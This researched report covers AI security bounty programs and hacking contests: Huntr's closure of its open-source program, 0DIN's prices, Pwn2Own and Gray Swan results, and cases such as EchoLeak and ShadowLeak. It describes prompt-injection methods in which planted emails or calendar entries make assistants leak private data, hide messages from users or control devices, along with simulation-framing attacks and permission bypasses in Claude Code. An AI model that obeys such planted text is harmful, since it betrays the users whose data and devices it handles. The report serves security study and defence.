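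The most common complaint was low-quality reports and spam, which 22 of the 51 listed. When the 90 ranked the problems by importance, however, they put researchers who cared more about money or CVEs than about security first, followed by pressure to review reports quickly. One maintainer worried that a researcher who didn't get an immediate reply might publish the flaw or exploit it. Another feared that people who reported bugs by email would now expect payment too.

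Interviewees and researchers often disagreed about how severe a flaw was. Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that overstated severity, and seven described attacks that worked only if the attacker already had administrator privileges. An administrator can usually damage the software without exploiting a bug. One interviewee thought some researchers chose the maximum on every part of the severity form to see whether they could get away with it.

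On March 20, 2025, Huntr published CVE-2024-9052, reporting that vLLM opened pickle data from other computers without checking it. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In a note quoted in OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability in vllm.distributed.GroupCoordinator.recv_object* (2025), vLLM's maintainers disputed the report, saying that vLLM doesn't use the code in the way Huntr described and that they had no part in the analysis or the decision to assign a CVE. Three weeks later, the CVE was rejected, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9052* (2025).

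Huntr's 45-day rule made this kind of dispute more likely. The rule prevented maintainers from keeping a real flaw hidden by ignoring the report, but it also meant that a busy team could discover that its software had a near-maximum severity rating it had never agreed to. Huntr also ran the bounty and assigned the CVE, so no independent body reviewed the flaw between the payment and the public warning.

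The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many free software projects, announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports from Huntr. Apache had never agreed to take part in the platform, but had reviewed its reports as a courtesy. It wrote that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", and that Huntr's reports seemed especially sloppy, even though most of the other reports Apache received also involved AI tools. Apache told Huntr about its decision and got no response.

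Researchers also had complaints. Only the first valid report of a flaw earned the bounty, even when a second was much clearer. One of the maintainers interviewed thought this was unfair. In a post listed by Palo Alto Networks, Huntr later described the usual process as writing long, tedious reports and then waiting months.

### From repairing libraries to winning contests

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on June 30, 2026, and locked all the existing ones on July 31. It promised to help process as many as possible in the month between. Any that remained would stay private and earn no bounty. Huntr doesn't say in its FAQ about the change how many there were.

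This was hard on researchers who had done valid work and were still waiting for an answer. It may also have been bad for users, because maintainers of the locked reports no longer faced publication after 90 days, which had given them a reason to act. Huntr told maintainers and researchers to save copies of their data and guaranteed access only until August 30. It suggested that projects move to GitHub's private reporting feature or a similar service.

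Huntr said its main reason was to relieve maintainers of triage. It also called standard bounties rigid and said that contests would let it pay researchers much faster. The complaints from Apache and others make the first reason believable. Huntr also has a commercial reason, since it says it is helping to strengthen Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' product for protecting AI systems. Thousands of attempts to trick an AI agent are probably more useful for that than another path traversal flaw in MLflow.

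In the new format, Huntr sets up the target itself, so it can decide what counts as a success without asking anyone. Huntr's *Inside Job* (2026), a contest that ended on September 14, offered $15,000 for extracting secrets from three AI agents, one of which simulated a customer service assistant for a fashion retailer. Participants had to type every attack by hand, and Huntr banned anyone who used automated tools. The 45 prizes ranged from $70 to $1,600. Some went to participants who succeeded with the shortest prompts, and others to those who completed the most objectives, with more points for objectives that few people had solved.

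Contests like this avoid most of the problems with the old program because nobody has to write long reports for volunteers to read. But the agents belong to fictional companies, so a successful attack doesn't lead to fixes in any library that people use. Two of the three objectives were to make an agent reveal the names of its internal tools, which is much like getting it to reveal its system prompt.

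Huntr hadn't reversed the closure by late August 2026. It kept the model file program open to ordinary reports but plans to eventually turn the program into a contest, after giving notice and processing the reports it has already received.

### Who pays now

The table shows where researchers can send reports about several kinds of open-source machine learning software, and whether they can expect a bounty.

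| Software | Where reports go | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Model file formats, such as Keras files | Huntr's model file program | Up to $3,000 when the program opened; $1,500 for pickle |
| LangChain | A disclosure program on the platform Intigriti, as of July 2026 | None |
| Langfuse, a tool for monitoring AI applications | The database company ClickHouse's program on Bugcrowd | Yes, under ClickHouse's rules |
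| Google's own open-source projects | Google's open-source bounty | Paused by October 2026 |
| Apache projects | The Apache Software Foundation | None |

LangChain is the clearest example of the move from paid to unpaid reports. In 2024, LangChain's *Updated security policy* named Huntr as its partner. Its *Security policy* now sends researchers to a "VDP bug bounty program" that, according to its Intigriti page, pays no bounties. Instead, LangChain offers researchers an answer within two working days for a critical flaw and 15 for a minor one. LangChain also had reason to be disappointed with the paid program, because Huntr marked many reports about LangChain as spam, informative or not applicable.

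Google paused its open-source bug bounty because of invalid AI-generated reports (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause probably covers TensorFlow, so one of the few libraries with a wealthy owner would also have no bounty.

PyTorch, vLLM and Nvidia's open-source tools appear to have no standing public bounty that covers all their code. Nvidia coordinated the disclosure of some flaws with Huntr, but that doesn't mean it paid for the reports. Huntr's model file program can cover a malicious PyTorch file, but it wouldn't cover a flaw that let a stranger take over a vLLM server remotely, even though that could expose every conversation the server handles.

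Langfuse suggests that a company that already runs a bounty could help fill these gaps by adding an open-source project to it. This works best when the company has a stake in the project and can assign engineers to fix flaws. It is much less likely to help a small library that a thousand companies use, because each can wait for another to pay.

Some of the largest AI companies have funded maintainers instead. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI together committed $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security. Part of the aim is to help maintainers use AI security tools in their normal work, and none of the money goes to outside researchers as rewards.

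There is a good case for spending the money this way. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research, found that maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the bulk reports they received from outsiders. The share was just as low before language models, so AI isn't the cause. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* suggests judging security work by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time, which would favor one careful report with a working patch over ten reports without patches.

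Huntr tried the same thing by paying for fixes, and those payments ended with the rest of the program. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in Keras and Skops, which shows that academics will sometimes search for flaws as part of their own research. Independent researchers who need to earn a living have less reason to spend a month on vLLM unless an outside buyer or a contest will pay for what they find.

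## What do cross-vendor buyers and timed contests add?

Cross-vendor buyers and timed contests pay for some findings that developers' own public bounties reject, and contests can show how one company's product compares with another's. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, buys ordinary jailbreaks of other companies' models, usually for $1,000 or less. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026, teams earned about $496,000 for attacks on AI software, and several won more for a single attack than Anthropic's standing bounty pays for any flaw. But buyers and contest organizers can't force developers to fix the flaws.

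### 0DIN: one price list for many companies' models

Mozilla's program is called 0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network. A 0day, or zero-day, is a flaw that the vendor hasn't yet had a chance to fix. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed 41 models and products from 14 developers, plus an entry for other models, with these prices:

| Flaw in a model | Price |
|---|---|
| Extracting the model's weights or architecture | $15,000 |
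| Planting harmful or misleading material in what the model reads or produces | $5,000 |
| Escaping the restricted environment in which the model runs code | $2,500 |
| Jailbreaking the model's safeguards | $500 to $1,000 |
| Extracting the system prompt | $100 |

Nobody could earn the $100, because 0DIN marked system prompts as not applicable for every model on the list. It also paid nothing for some jailbreaks of particular models, such as getting drug information out of Claude or Grok, or copyright violations by Grok or Amazon's Nova. Most researchers cannot earn the top price, since 0DIN's terms of October 2, 2026 require enough information to replicate a closed model.

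The jailbreak price matters most, because the large developers' public bounties exclude ordinary jailbreaks. For hijacked applications, researchers usually earn more by reporting to the vendor. Under the October terms, stealing data through a prompt injection is rated low to medium severity and pays at most $2,500. That is a third of OpenAI's maximum for such an attack and a sixth of Google's.

A researcher can first send 0DIN a short abstract, and within three business days 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and what it might pay. After receiving the full report, it tries to validate the flaw within two weeks. It then signs a contract with the researcher and promises to submit payment within 30 days. 0DIN also pays for some duplicate reports. If the flaw is low-severity, the second reporter gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth. If it is more serious, researchers who report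 it within seven days of the first report split the reward.

Mozilla doesn't appear to have said publicly how it funds the bounties, but 0DIN advertises protection for AI systems and "real-time GenAI intelligence on emerging threats" on its home page. 0DIN also turns some reports into probes, automated tests that try a known attack on a model. According to daily.dev's *0DIN is open sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, Mozilla released its scanner as free software with 179 community probes and six from the bounty program.

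A company that sells protection may profit if flaws stay unfixed, and 0DIN's publication rules do little to remove this worry for models. For a flaw in an application, 0DIN gives the vendor up to 120 days to fix it, or publishes within 30 days if the vendor doesn't answer three attempts at contact. Flaws in models have no deadline, and 0DIN publishes them when it alone decides that they no longer have a material effect on mainstream models. Until then, it knows about a working attack that potential customers would want protection from.

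In 0DIN's defense, it tries to notify the vendor after signing the contract, and the vendor can ask for the full report. The terms list no charge for this. A fixed deadline could also make working jailbreaks public, because developers often can't repair a model on schedule. These are good reasons for the policy, but outsiders can't tell whether the conflict of interest does any harm without knowing how long flaws stay open after 0DIN notifies the vendor.

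### Pwn2Own: attacks on a stage

Pwn2Own began in Vancouver in 2007. The Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest and also buys flaws outside it. Contestants prepare their attacks in advance but must demonstrate them on site within a time limit. Under the 2026 rules, each contestant may register only once per target. That year, the first team to break an AI target with new flaws generally earned the full prize and later teams earned half. An attack that used a known flaw, which the organizers call a collision, still earned something.

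Pwn2Own added an AI category when it moved to Berlin in 2025. Researchers earned $140,000 for AI targets that year, out of $1,078,750 in total (SecurityWeek, *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025). For the May 2026 contest, the organizers split AI into four categories: databases, coding agents, software for running models locally, and Nvidia products. Total prize money rose to $1,298,250 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The individual prizes for AI targets in Childs's daily results add up to about $496,000, or 38% of the total.

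| AI target, May 2026 | Outcomes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex (coding agent) | 3 wins, 1 collision, 1 failure | $90,000 |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit (gives isolated programs access to Nvidia chips) | 2 wins, 1 failure | $75,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 collisions | $70,000 |
| LiteLLM (passes requests to different models) | 1 win, 1 partial collision, 1 collision | $65,750 |
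| LM Studio (runs models locally) | 2 wins | $60,000 |
| Cursor (coding agent) | 2 wins | $45,000 |
| Nvidia Megatron Bridge (converts model files) | 3 wins, 1 collision | $42,500 |
| Ollama (runs models locally) | 1 partial collision | $28,000 |
| Chroma (database for AI applications) | 1 win | $20,000 |
| Oracle's AI database | 1 failure | $0 |

The Claude results show how differently a contest and a bounty treat the same flaw. All four attacks worked on stage, but the organizers counted every one as a collision. Three still earned $20,000 each, twice the maximum in Anthropic's own bounty that month. The bounty would probably have closed most of these reports privately as duplicates. At Pwn2Own, the public learned that a flaw Anthropic already knew about still worked against Claude Code.

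Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three companies' coding agents to similar causes. The agents rely on older developer tools with powerful features that attackers can abuse, and they ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. These are flaws in products and permissions, so the contest provides little evidence of how well the models themselves resist persuasion.

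A contest on fixed dates also gives researchers a reason to hold back a flaw until the event, which leaves users exposed in the meantime. Researchers take a risk too, as Trend Micro points out, because an update could break an attack on Ollama that took weeks to develop. In 2026, the organizers received a record number of entries and had to turn some away, and more contestants withdrew than the organizers had expected. After the contest, vendors have 90 days to release patches before the organizers publish the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

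### Zero Day Quest: a vendor's bounty with a deadline

Microsoft's Zero Day Quest is a contest on the company's own products. Researchers submit flaws during a qualifying period and work with Microsoft's engineers at a live event. For the 2026 edition, the qualifying period ran from August 4 to October 4, 2025, and covered Copilot, Azure and other cloud products, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Offers $5 Million at Zero Day Quest Hacking Contest* (2025).

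The advertised prize pools are much larger than the payments. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than $1.6 million in awards from a possible $4 million, for over 600 submissions. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* (2026) reports that Microsoft paid $2.3 million of a possible $5 million in 2026, for about 700 submissions. That is about $3,300 per submission. Microsoft counted about 80 high-impact flaws, and even if those had earned all the money, the average would have been under $29,000. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported a cap of $100,000 for one flaw.

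The event attracts a lot of research to Microsoft's products, but these totals combine cloud and AI findings, so they don't show how much of it concerned AI. Many of the 2026 findings involved identity controls or the separation between customers, which are familiar problems in cloud software.

### Gray Swan: thousands of attempts on agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which people try to make agents misbehave in simulated settings. The sponsors include the developers of some of the models under attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one. "Indirect" prompt injection is another name for third-party prompt injection.

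| | Agent contest, March 8–April 6, 2025 | Indirect injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

These contests pay only a few dollars per success, far less than an ordinary bounty, but they reward volume. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set aside $86,000 for the people with the most successes and split another $45,000 among successful attacks. It offered $300 to the first person to break one model on every task in a weekly round. It also paid $10,000 to people who found harmless requests that the models refused, which was useful because a developer could otherwise improve its results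 by making an agent refuse nearly everything. Like Huntr's newer contest, the challenge banned automated tools.

The 2025 contest included both planted attacks and attacks typed directly to the agent. Measured by user session, planted attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The overall session rate was 12.7%, much higher than the 3.4% in the table, presumably because a session could include many attempts.

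The later contest used only planted attacks and made it harder to succeed. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked that its final answer gave the user no sign of the attack.

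Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios. The attacks that beat it were unusually effective against the other models, working between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of attacks, in which participants told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A bounty limited to one company's products would probably not reveal this kind of shared weakness.

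### Does a staged target prove anything?

Gray Swan's participants had advantages a criminal usually wouldn't have. They could see the conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

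The rates include failed attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker who reuses a proven method could succeed far more often. The term "upper bound" is therefore too strong if it suggests that no attacker could do better. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the versions customers use may be easier or harder to attack.

The comparison between models is more convincing than the rates because participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. This matters because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did well, are among the paper's authors. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also argues for contests on the grounds that a fixed set of test attacks soon goes out of date, whereas people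 adapt to new defenses as real attackers do.

Gray Swan has since tried to make its targets more realistic. It repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026, and in October it opened a larger one, IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (a model developer). According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), IPI Black tests the agent software that companies ship, rather than a model in a simplified setting.

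More realistic contests need more skilled participants. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge. A low attack success rate in a future contest could therefore mean that the agents are safer or that the best attackers have stopped entering.

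### How the three arrangements compare

| | Vendor's standing bounty | 0DIN | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The vendor | 0DIN | Pwn2Own: the organizer. Gray Swan in 2025: AI judges, with appeals to government experts. Zero Day Quest: Microsoft |
| Speed of payment | Varies; often soon after the vendor accepts the report | Within 30 days of a contract, after about two weeks of validation | Pwn2Own announces most prizes the same day; Gray Swan calculates many of them after a round or at the end |
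| Must the vendor respond? | Only under its own rules | No, but 0DIN can publish application flaws without its cooperation | Pwn2Own: no, but publication follows after 90 days. Gray Swan: no deadline |
| Are results published? | Often only with the vendor's permission | Application flaws, yes; model flaws when 0DIN decides | Pwn2Own: outcomes at once, details later. Gray Swan: success rates and a few attacks. Zero Day Quest: totals |

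Gray Swan gives developers its results as data to learn from rather than a list of bugs to fix. After the indirect injection contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. The public got 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model. Withholding the other attacks limits the help to criminals, but it also prevents customers from checking whether a developer has fixed the weaknesses in its agent.

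A standing bounty has a different problem, a conflict of interest, because the vendor judges reports about its own product and saves money when it rejects them. When Mozilla pays for flaws in Firefox under its *Client Bug Bounty Program*, researchers may help rate a flaw, but a Mozilla committee makes the final decision. The best defense of this arrangement is that the vendor's engineers know the code and are the ones who can repair it. Mozilla's committee consults the engineers who work on the affected code, while an outside buyer may have to judge a closed product from its behavior alone.

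0DIN requires that a flaw be unreported when the researcher submits it, so someone who goes to OpenAI first and gets a rejection may have nothing left to sell. This makes it difficult for 0DIN to act as a check on vendors by buying flaws they wrongly reject. It is safer to send 0DIN an abstract first, wait up to three business days for an estimate, and then decide which of the two should get the full report.

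## What have the programs found in AI products?

Outside researchers have found hundreds of flaws in AI companies' products, but only a few are public in any detail. In the best-known cases, planted text made an AI assistant leak its user's private data. Conventional software flaws are probably more common, although the large developers don't appear to publish a breakdown. Few reports on record involve bad behavior by a model alone, mainly because the public programs don't pay for them.

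### Totals for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's security program paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its rules excluded most problems with what the model says, which means few of the 409 can have been jailbreaks or hallucinations. The total also excludes any flaws that OpenAI fixed without paying a reward.

Google's figures for AI bugs are mostly payment totals. In 2024, it paid $55,000 and received about 150 reports, of which one in six, or about 25, led to important improvements, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. In 2025, it paid $890,000 for AI flaws, 16 times as much. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes its first hacking event devoted to AI, an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, which brought in more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That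 event probably accounts for almost half of the year's AI payments, and the increase doesn't mean that Google's AI products became less secure by the same factor.

Microsoft publishes combined totals for all its products. Microsoft (2025) counted more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in the year to June 2025. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* gives 2,531 eligible reports for the following year.

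| Program and period | What the company counted | Number | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security program, April 2023–March 2026 | Rewarded vulnerabilities | 409 | Total unknown |
| Google, AI flaws, 2024 | Reports received | About 150 | $55,000 |
| Google, AI flaws, 2025 | Payments only | Unknown | $890,000 |
| Microsoft, all products, July 2024–June 2025 | Potential vulnerabilities | More than 1,000 | $17 million |
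| Microsoft, all products, July 2025–June 2026 | Eligible reports | 2,531 | More than $20 million |

Each company counts something different, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Even Microsoft's two years are hard to compare, because one figure is for vulnerabilities and the other is for eligible reports. Microsoft also widened its scope between the two periods to include some outside code that its services depend on. ITPro reports that this change led to more than 300 additional reports and $800,000 in awards. Those awards account for about a quarter of the increase in payments, and none of the additional reports necessarily concerned AI.

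The makeup of Google's $890,000 AI total is also not entirely clear. heise online's *Google* reports that $390,000 of it came from the dedicated AI program that opened in October 2025, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. Google had paid a little over $430,000 for AI flaws from 2023 until that program opened, including $55,000 in 2024. Adding the other $375,000 or so to the larger estimate for the new program gives about $765,000, which is $125,000 less than the reported total. The total may include AI flaws that Google's other programs paid for, such as its Chrome program, which added rewards for problems in AI features in 2025.

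AI's share of Google's bounty payments grew from about 0.5% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. Chrome and cloud services still had much larger shares, each earning researchers more than $3.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

### Are AI flaws becoming more common?

HackerOne announced in 2025 that valid reports of prompt injection had risen 540% in a year, and that the number of customer programs with AI in scope had grown 270%, to 1,121. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) puts the increase in all valid AI reports at 210%.

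These percentages are less alarming when compared with each other. The number of programs that accepted AI reports grew to 3.7 times its earlier level, while the number of valid AI reports grew to 3.1 times. The average program therefore received about 16% fewer valid AI reports than a year earlier:

3.1 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.84

This might be because many programs added AI late in the year, or because the newcomers had simpler products. Either way, most of the growth in AI reports could have come from companies inviting them. But reports of prompt injection grew faster than the number of programs, rising about 73% per program by the same calculation. It's hard to know how much this matters without the original number of reports, since a rise from 10 to 64 would also be 540%.

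Some older kinds of flaw became less common on HackerOne over the same period. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* lists cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, and SQL injection, in which text typed into a form changes a command sent to a database. Authorization flaws, such as the missing ownership check in a chat service, became more common. Finding them requires knowing who should be allowed to do what in a particular product, so automatic scanners are less likely to catch them.

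### How serious were they?

The severity of the flaws is even harder to establish than their number. Anthropic's HackerOne page showed a percentage breakdown by severity in May 2026, but *Security Page*, HackerOne's guide to such pages, explains response times and reward tables without defining a severity percentage. HackerOne's separate customer dashboard sorts submissions by the severity marked on each report. If the public percentages work the same way, they may include reports that Anthropic rejected, and a large share of critical reports might mean only that many researchers overrated their findings.

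The size of the rewards is a rough indicator of how severe the findings were. At the Tokyo event, Google paid an average of about $5,700 per report. Two months later, it held a similar event for its cloud services in Sunnyvale, California, and paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each, more than twice the Tokyo average. The AI findings were probably less severe, but Google's rewards also reflect what it expects to have to pay skilled researchers in each field.

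Companies don't always fix the valid flaws that researchers report. HackerOne (2026) reports that the number of valid reports still open on its platform rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies resolved critical flaws much faster than before. These figures cover all software, and those for AI products alone could be better or worse.

### Six findings on the public record

Individual cases show more clearly than the totals how AI products fail. The table covers six findings from 2025 and 2026. The Gemini calendar attack is an example from Google's list of qualifying bugs, and the Claude Code and Microsoft cloud entries each describe a group of flaws.

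| Finding | Reported and fixed | How it reached the company | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock screen bypass through Gemini on Android phones | Google rewarded it in 2025; exact dates unknown | Google's bounty | Unknown |
| Cross-customer flaws in Microsoft's cloud and AI services | Reported for Zero Day Quest 2026; fix dates unknown | Microsoft's contest | Part of $2.3 million |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Reported January 2025; fixed May 2025 | Direct contact with Microsoft; no known bounty | Unknown |
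| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT | Reported June 18, 2025; fixed early August 2025 | OpenAI's program on Bugcrowd | Unknown |
| Calendar entry that controls a home through Gemini | Google listed it in October 2025; other dates unknown | Google's example of a qualifying bug | Unknown |
| Skipped permission requests in Claude Code | Anthropic was working on a general fix in May 2026 | Anthropic's bounty accepts them | Unknown |

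### Ordinary flaws in AI products

The Gemini lock screen bypass involved a conventional access-control error, which a voice assistant without a language model could also have had. An assistant that works on a locked phone has to refuse some requests until the owner unlocks it. Researchers found logic errors in how Google had built Gemini into its devices, and heise online reports that these could be used to get past the lock screen. Someone who stole the phone might then reach things that the owner had protected.

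heise online and SecurityWeek describe this finding as part of Google's Android program, which paid about $2.9 million in 2025. If that program paid the reward, Google may not have counted the finding as an AI flaw.

Microsoft's 2026 contest produced a larger group of conventional findings. Besides the weaknesses in identity controls and customer separation, SecurityWeek reports exposed credentials and chains of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server send requests for them. The server may have access to internal systems that outsiders can't reach.

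According to Microsoft, many of these issues could affect other customers only if an attacker combined them with a second kind of vulnerability. The researchers worked inside authorized test environments, so they showed an important step of an attack but not necessarily a complete theft from another customer.

Microsoft's results combine cloud and AI services, but they suggest that many of the worst problems in AI services come from the systems they run on. The open-source libraries underneath AI products have a similar record, and path traversal is the most common flaw in Huntr's reports.

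### Where the model meets its tools

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Before answering, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context, the text that the model reads. An attacker could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve. The email's hidden purpose was to make Copilot send other material from the context outside the company.

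Attackers could exploit a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the flaw exposed any data in Copilot's context, and that researchers at Aim Labs, part of an AI security company, told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published the finding on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said customers didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

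In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past several defenses in turn, including a filter Microsoft had built to detect planted instructions and a protection that removed links. This helps explain how a company can fix a prompt injection vulnerability without training the model to ignore every malicious email. Engineers can block the route by which the data leaves, so that it doesn't reach the attacker even if the model follows the email's instructions.

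ShadowLeak was a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user connected the agent to Gmail and asked it to research that day's messages. One message came from an attacker and contained instructions that could be hidden from the user as white text on a white background. The agent found an employee's name and address in another email and sent them to a server the researchers controlled.

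In EchoLeak, data leaked when the user's application displayed something the attacker had chosen, such as an image. In ShadowLeak, data leaked directly from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers and network would have seen nothing unusual. This made the attack harder for customers to detect or stop.

Radware's researchers found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate. It was much harder to make the agent's browsing tool send private data to a suspicious address, and their early attempts failed. They eventually reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests but didn't say how many tests they ran, so it's unclear how strong the evidence is that the attack was reliable.

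The researchers reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3, 77 days after the first report. Radware doesn't mention a payment. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which explicitly accepts third-party prompt injection, launched more than six months later. The older program could therefore lead to a fix for agent hijacking before OpenAI had published a clear category for it.

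Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak. The difference is weak evidence about which company responds faster, because the two products had different defenses and Microsoft may have needed to change more of them.

In the Gemini example, a manipulated Google Calendar entry opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off, according to heise online's report on the launch of Google's AI program. The assistant may read the entry while helping its owner with something else and mistake the attacker's text for a request. Google lists this among the harmful actions that qualify for its highest category of reward. This shows that Google takes the attack seriously, but the list doesn't show who found it or whether Google paid for it.

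In Claude Code, the flaws bypassed the permission request. A command that ran without one could read or change files that the programmer never meant to share, such as passwords and unpublished code. Anthropic was working on a general fix, which implies that it had seen many bypasses, but its policy doesn't include the number of reports or any evidence of harm to users. Anthropic pays only once for flaws with a shared cause, so the general fix could also mean that many findings count as one paid vulnerability.

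These four cases follow a pattern that security researchers already knew. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both had what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The calendar attack needed only the attacker's text and control of the devices, because it aimed to change something rather than steal data.

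Most useful assistants, such as those that help with email, need access to both private data and text written by strangers. The most practical defense is often to limit where the assistant can send data or to have it ask the user before sending. The Claude Code bypasses show that asking the user can fail too.

### Behavior that comes from the model alone

The public bounties have produced very little evidence about models that behave badly when no attacker has planted text and the surrounding software has no fault. Researchers who find these problems may report them through a feedback form or post them on social media, and neither counts toward any bounty's total.

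Most of what is known comes from the safeguard bounties. In Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration, for example, two people found a universal jailbreak. Those programs provide almost no evidence about failures such as an agent deleting the wrong files through its own poor judgment or a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to harm themselves.

OpenAI's safety program might eventually fill part of this gap, since its wording allows reports of harmful actions that involve no attacker. It is too early to tell, because the program's first two rewards could have been for anything in scope, including ways around account bans.

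### Which group does the record favor?

What the programs appear to have found depends on whether one looks at published cases or at totals. Among published cases, prompt injections and other flaws involving tools get the most attention. Google's program also concentrates on them. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, describes the program's focus as including data leaks and harmful actions caused by third-party prompt injection. Much of Google's $890,000 probably went to such findings.

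The 409 vulnerabilities from OpenAI's program are more likely to be mostly conventional, because it began as a conventional security bounty when ChatGPT had few tools for an attacker to hijack.

A figure from HackerOne appears to point the other way, but it mixes conventional flaws with ones that depend on the model. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told Security Boulevard that 65% of the AI vulnerabilities in HackerOne's report were related to "complex AI security issues like prompt injection, exposed endpoints, and model manipulation". An exposed endpoint is usually an ordinary mistake, in which a company leaves an interface to its server open to people who shouldn't have access. The figure also covers only findings that someone had already labeled as AI vulnerabilities, which would exclude many ordinary bugs in AI companies' products.

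### Why these cases became public

Even 20 detailed public write-ups would cover less than 5% of the 409 flaws OpenAI has rewarded. The published cases are also unlikely to be typical, because companies often control when researchers may publish, and researchers have little reason to spend days writing about a minor authorization error that earned them a few hundred dollars.

Researchers have more reason to publicize a dramatic flaw. Aim Labs promoted EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, while Willison saw it as a variant of a familiar attack. Both can be right, since earlier attacks often needed the victim to click a link. But Aim Labs' description is the kind that gets a flaw into the news, and a name like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak makes the flaw easier to remember.

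Security companies also publish to attract customers. Radware ends its account of ShadowLeak by inviting readers to a webinar and to the private test of a product for protecting agents. The account also recommends continuous monitoring of what an agent does and intends, which fits that product. Such companies have a financial reason to look for flaws their own products might stop and to emphasize how badly existing defenses perform. That doesn't make the ShadowLeak finding false, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

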